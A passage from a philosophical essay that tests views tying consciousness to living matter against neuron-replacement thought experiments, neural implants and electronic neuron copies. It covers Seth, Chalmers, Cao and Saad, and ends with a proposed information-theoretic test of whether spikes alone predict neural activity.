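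In mixed tissue this is a serious problem, because the chips would have to release and sense real gas. The problem gets easier as chips replace the living cells. Once both the sender and the receivers are chips, only the effects of the gas matter, and a computer can work those out without following every molecule. Diffusion also smooths out differences in concentration, so the computer could calculate the gas level at far fewer than four million points. The middle stage of replacement is probably the hardest, as with the converters in Chalmers's story.

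In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth also cites a finding by the neuroscientists Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels that some neurons apparently fire to clear metabolic waste. He infers that a perfect silicon substitute would need a silicon metabolism, and concludes that the replacement argument "fails at its first hurdle".

A chip could fire at the right moments without producing the waste, as long as it had a variable that rose and fell as the waste would. The later version of the electronic lobster neuron had a variable that represented the movement of calcium inside the cell, though it contained no calcium. The chip's spikes wouldn't protect it from anything, but neighbouring cells respond to a spike whatever its purpose. If that purpose matters to experience, the chip does lack something important, but the difficulty of copying a neuron isn't evidence that it matters.

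Seth also sets too high a standard when he writes that only another biological neuron, and ideally the same one, could seamlessly replace a neuron. Noise would make even the same neuron fail a strict test of seamless replacement. A fairer test, as with the silicon copy of the rat neuron, is whether the replacement matches the neuron as closely as the neuron matches itself on repeated trials. No published chip has passed that test across the conditions a neuron normally meets, but nobody has shown that no chip could.

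Evolution can also make a function depend on its material in silicon. Seth describes how the engineer Adrian Thompson used a process modelled on natural selection to configure FPGA chips in the 1990s. Some of the resulting circuits depended on how their components were positioned relative to the power supply, and others worked only at certain room temperatures. This supports Cao's view that evolved systems are hard to copy, but it weakens the idea that only living things depend on their material in this way.

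Several of Seth's other arguments concern digital computers and mostly do not apply to the hybrids. He points out that only the order of steps matters in an algorithm, whereas a brain runs in continuous time. But the San Diego team's electronic neuron was an analog circuit that also ran in continuous time. He also notes that a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet. The electronic neuron was more than a simulation in one respect, because it passed real current into real cells, although its "calcium" was only a voltage.

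Even if Godfrey-Smith and Cao are right that only something very like a neuron can do what a neuron does, Chalmers's principle could still be true, because it concerns what follows *if* two systems have the same functional organisation. *The Limits of Artificial Consciousness*, a student essay that builds on Godfrey-Smith, objects that the principle would then be trivial, since it would imply only that identical brains have identical experiences. This objection goes too far. The principle would have far fewer implications for silicon, but it would still cover Block's imagined neurons with different ions, and it would still imply that the material matters only through what it does.

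### If every part must be living

Even if consciousness requires living matter in some way, a biological naturalist still has to say how much of it a conscious system needs and where in the system it must be.

The strictest version of these views requires every part of a conscious being to be alive. This is literally false, because people with pacemakers and steel hips are conscious. Even a healthy body contains much that isn't alive, including the sodium ions whose movement produces a spike. The requirement must therefore apply only to the parts that process signals, but sensory implants are a problem for that version too. People with cochlear implants hear, although part of the chain between a sound and their experience of it is electronic. The PRIMA patients saw an electronic image and a natural one together in a single scene.

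A defender can reply that an implant, like a loudspeaker, only supplies a signal and is not part of what makes up the experience. Saad (2024), in *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, uses the "base" of an experience to mean a physical state that is enough, given the laws of nature, to produce it, and that has no smaller part that would also be enough. The strict view is then that every experience has a wholly biological base. Implant users are not counterexamples, because the base of their hearing or sight is presumably in the living brain.

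This version has a problem once the base includes a chip. Suppose someone's colour experience has a base of 50 million neurons, and a surgeon replaces one of them with a chip. If all 50 million were essential, replacing that one neuron would end the whole experience. A defender can reasonably answer that the remaining 49,999,999 are enough for practically the same experience, since people lose neurons throughout life without noticing. But the same answer works for the second chip and the third, until too few living neurons remain. The defender has then dropped the requirement that every part be alive and has to say how many parts must be.

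### If a certain share must be living

A view that requires a certain share of a conscious brain to be living has to specify how that share is measured. The cerebellum contains roughly 80 percent of the brain's neurons but only about a tenth of its weight. The cortex, with the white matter beneath it, contains about 19 percent of the neurons and about 80 percent of the weight. Suppose that at least half of a conscious brain must be living. If the share is measured by neurons, a person with a silicon cerebellum would be unconscious, while a person with a silicon cortex could still be conscious. Measuring by weight gives the opposite result. The second result is easier to believe, but only because people already think the cortex matters more to experience, for reasons unrelated to its weight.

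Views that tie consciousness to living matter must also say whether experience ends at a threshold or fades by degrees. If the threshold is exactly half, replacing a single neuron with a chip can end all experience. If experience instead dims in proportion to the silicon, the result is someone like Chalmers's Joe, whose experience has faded but who still believes it is vivid. A defender could respond with Mogensen's argument from vagueness, or accept that Joe is possible, as Block more or less does.

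None of the cases helps locate a threshold at which replacing neurons would end consciousness. Implant users have lost sensory cells but no part of the brain. The lobster circuit was at most 7 percent electronic, and a lobster's stomach ganglion is unlikely to have experiences. ReplaceNet's score fell without a sudden break, but that isn't evidence that consciousness fades by degrees, because the score only measures how well a model predicts recorded spikes.

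### If the parts in a certain role must be living

A more promising view is that only certain parts have to be living, because of what they do. Saad points out that such hybrid views have received little attention, although many familiar theories can take this form. According to global workspace theory, for example, a person becomes conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it to many systems at once. A hybrid version could require the workspace to consist of neurons but allow silicon elsewhere. Seth's account suggests another version, in which the essential parts are those that regulate the body. A silicon visual cortex might then leave consciousness intact as long as the regions that control heartbeat and breathing remained alive.

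The hybrids have barely tested views that tie consciousness to living matter. Cochlear and retinal implants replace cells that hardly any theory treats as essential to consciousness, the memory prosthesis replaced no neurons in patients, and the cerebellar chip worked in unconscious rats.

That safety is partly luck, since surgeons avoid replacing the tissue that matters most. If engineers successfully replaced a patch of visual cortex, a defender could also protect the view by deciding afterward that the essential role had been in the frontal lobes. To avoid this, defenders need to name the role before the operation. They also have to explain why that role requires living matter when silicon is acceptable in neighboring tissue. Because they have picked out the region by its function, a functionalist will ask why the function isn't enough. Seth at least has the beginnings of an answer, because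 regulating the body is closely connected with being alive.

### If the whole must be a living system

The least demanding requirement is that a conscious system must be alive as a whole, whatever implants it contains. Every subject in the cases who can report an experience easily meets it. Saad argues that people should debate a similar thesis, that having experiences requires having biological states of some kind, but he doesn't argue that it is true.

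This requirement may allow more than its defenders want. At the end of Chalmers's series, the person has a silicon brain in a living body. The heart still beats, the gut digests food, and the skin and liver cells rebuild themselves. If the person counts as a living system, a completely silicon brain meets the requirement, and the biological naturalist has no disagreement with Chalmers about this person. They would disagree about the same silicon brain in a robot's body.

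Most biological naturalists would probably object that the brain has to take part in the body's life in the right way. A silicon brain would take part to some extent by controlling breathing and finding food. It wouldn't rebuild itself or depend on the liver for its own survival, though it would need a living body if it ran on blood sugar. A defender who says this isn't enough is again requiring living matter in a certain role.

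The CL1 raises the opposite problem, because its neurons are alive but depend on a machine to stay alive. Seth describes brain organoids, which usually lack a body, as an interesting test of whether consciousness needs one. He worries more about consciousness appearing by accident in organoids than in the next generation of language models. If his concern is justified, living cells might be enough without a self-sustaining organism around them. Dependence on a machine doesn't by itself rule out consciousness, since people on dialysis need one to filter their blood.

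### A non-physicalist answer

All the views so far treat matter as basic and concern which kinds of matter can produce experience. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, instead treat experience as fundamental and a brain as how a mind looks from outside. They call this view biological idealism. On this view, an individual subject exists only where a living system produces and maintains its own boundary, so replacing a neuron with a chip removes part of the subject, even if the chip copies what the neuron did.

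They predict that gradual replacement would cause growing depersonalisation, a sense of detachment from oneself. Thoughts might begin to feel mechanical or foreign, until only "a speaking automaton" remained. As partial support, they cite people with artificial limbs, one of whom compared wearing the limb to fitting something dead to a live body. But ordinary artificial limbs provide little or no natural sensation, so a functionalist would also expect them to feel foreign.

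Bekkers and Ciaunica also say that a person who reported no change after complete replacement would be evidence against their view. But in the case they describe, the silicon brain keeps all the person's behaviour, including reports, so the person would report no change even if their view were correct. The report could test their view only if the chips did not match the neurons perfectly.

Some views that tie consciousness to living matter treat being a subject as all or nothing, while allowing the richness of experience to vary. This makes a patient with a living body and a silicon brain hard for them to explain. The body still maintains a boundary between itself and its surroundings, so they need to say why the patient is no longer a subject.

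### Borderline life

Views that require life for consciousness need a definition of life, which is hard to give. Dried tardigrades, which are tiny animals, show almost no metabolism but revive when they get wet. Mature human red blood cells have no nucleus and can't make new proteins to replace worn-out ones. Michael Levin's laboratory has assembled frog cells into "xenobots", small moving clusters unlike anything in the frog's life cycle. *Diverse Intelligence*, a commentary on Seth's paper, argues that hybrids of evolved and engineered material make it very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what consciousness could be made of.

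A blurred boundary doesn't by itself refute the requirement. People need oxygen even though no one can say exactly how little is too little. Functionalists have blurred boundaries too, because Chalmers requires sameness at a "fine enough" grain, and no one knows exactly how fine that is.

Still, hybrids would make the problem harder to ignore. Whether a dried tardigrade is alive hardly matters to theories of consciousness, because it does nothing that looks like thinking. A person with 40 percent of their neurons replaced could hold a conversation, yet their brain would be a borderline case of living tissue. A biological naturalist would have to accept that such a person is borderline conscious or tie consciousness to a property with a clearer boundary than life. Seth defers the question of what counts as a living system.

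### What imperfect copies are evidence for

The electronic copies of single neurons still produce many spikes at the wrong times. A biological naturalist can fairly say that biological naturalism predicts these errors. If a neuron's function is inseparable from its chemistry, copies without that chemistry should keep making such errors.

Functionalists would also expect errors from a young technology, so the errors hardly favour either side yet. How they change should be more informative. If engineers keep reducing them until the chip differs from the cell no more than the cell varies from trial to trial, the claim that silicon can't replace a neuron will look weak, at least under the conditions tested. If the errors stop shrinking and disappear only when someone adds real metabolism, Cao's argument will look very strong. Sceptics should choose the test conditions. Based on Chintaluri and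 Vogels' finding, one option is to record a neuron and its copy for hours with little input, when a spike is more likely to come from the cell's own metabolism than from its neighbours.

Functionalist arguments deserve the same scrutiny. *The Limits of Artificial Consciousness* considers the argument that artificial arms already show silicon taking over from living parts. It replies that a blow to an artificial arm causes no pain in the arm, and concludes that function isn't enough for experience. This reply fails because an arm without pain sensors doesn't have the same function as a living one. The original argument also fails, because an artificial arm matches a natural one only very roughly, and the disputed question is whether experience survives when a fine-grained copy replaces brain tissue.

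Every success in the laboratory reproduces function more coarsely than Chalmers's conclusion requires. Cochlear implants, for example, let people follow speech with a dozen or so electrodes. This shows that the brain can do a lot with a crude signal, but not that a crude copy of the auditory cortex would be good enough. A functionalist who cites such results as evidence that material doesn't matter assumes that what held for a coarse function will hold for a fine one.

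The two views come close when functional organisation is described in very fine detail. Seth concedes that the special properties of living matter might turn out to be patterns of functional organisation at a smaller scale, but he doesn't mind because life would still matter. Chalmers could accept this too, since his principle allows as much detail as necessary. They would then agree that a copy of everything a neuron does, including its metabolism, could be conscious. Seth would call such a copy alive, though the label would probably not matter to Chalmers.

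Some of the remaining disagreement about grain is measurable. Seth cites recent work on whether a coarse description of a system is "closed", meaning that finer details add nothing to its predictions. Let $X_t$ be the detailed state of some brain tissue at time $t$, including its chemistry, and let $Y_t$ be a coarser description, such as the recent spikes of every neuron. The spikes are closed if

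$$I(Y_{t+1};\,X_t \mid Y_t) = 0$$

The left side is the information that the detailed state gives about the next spikes, beyond what the recent spikes give. If it is zero, a chip that handles spikes correctly can do the neuron's job without tracking the chemistry. It can't be zero when the level of an anaesthetic is changing, because the drug alters the next spikes in a way that can't be predicted from the earlier ones. In ordinary waking life it might be close to zero in some regions and well above zero in others.

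Nobody can record every neuron and its chemistry, so for now researchers can only estimate how well spikes alone predict later spikes, and only in small pieces of tissue. Models such as ReplaceNet already make such predictions, but their errors come partly from the thousands of cells that the electrodes miss. With a good measurement, engineers would know how much of a neuron they have to copy. If spikes turned out to be enough, Cao's argument would be much weaker, but Block could still maintain that the underlying chemistry produces the experience.
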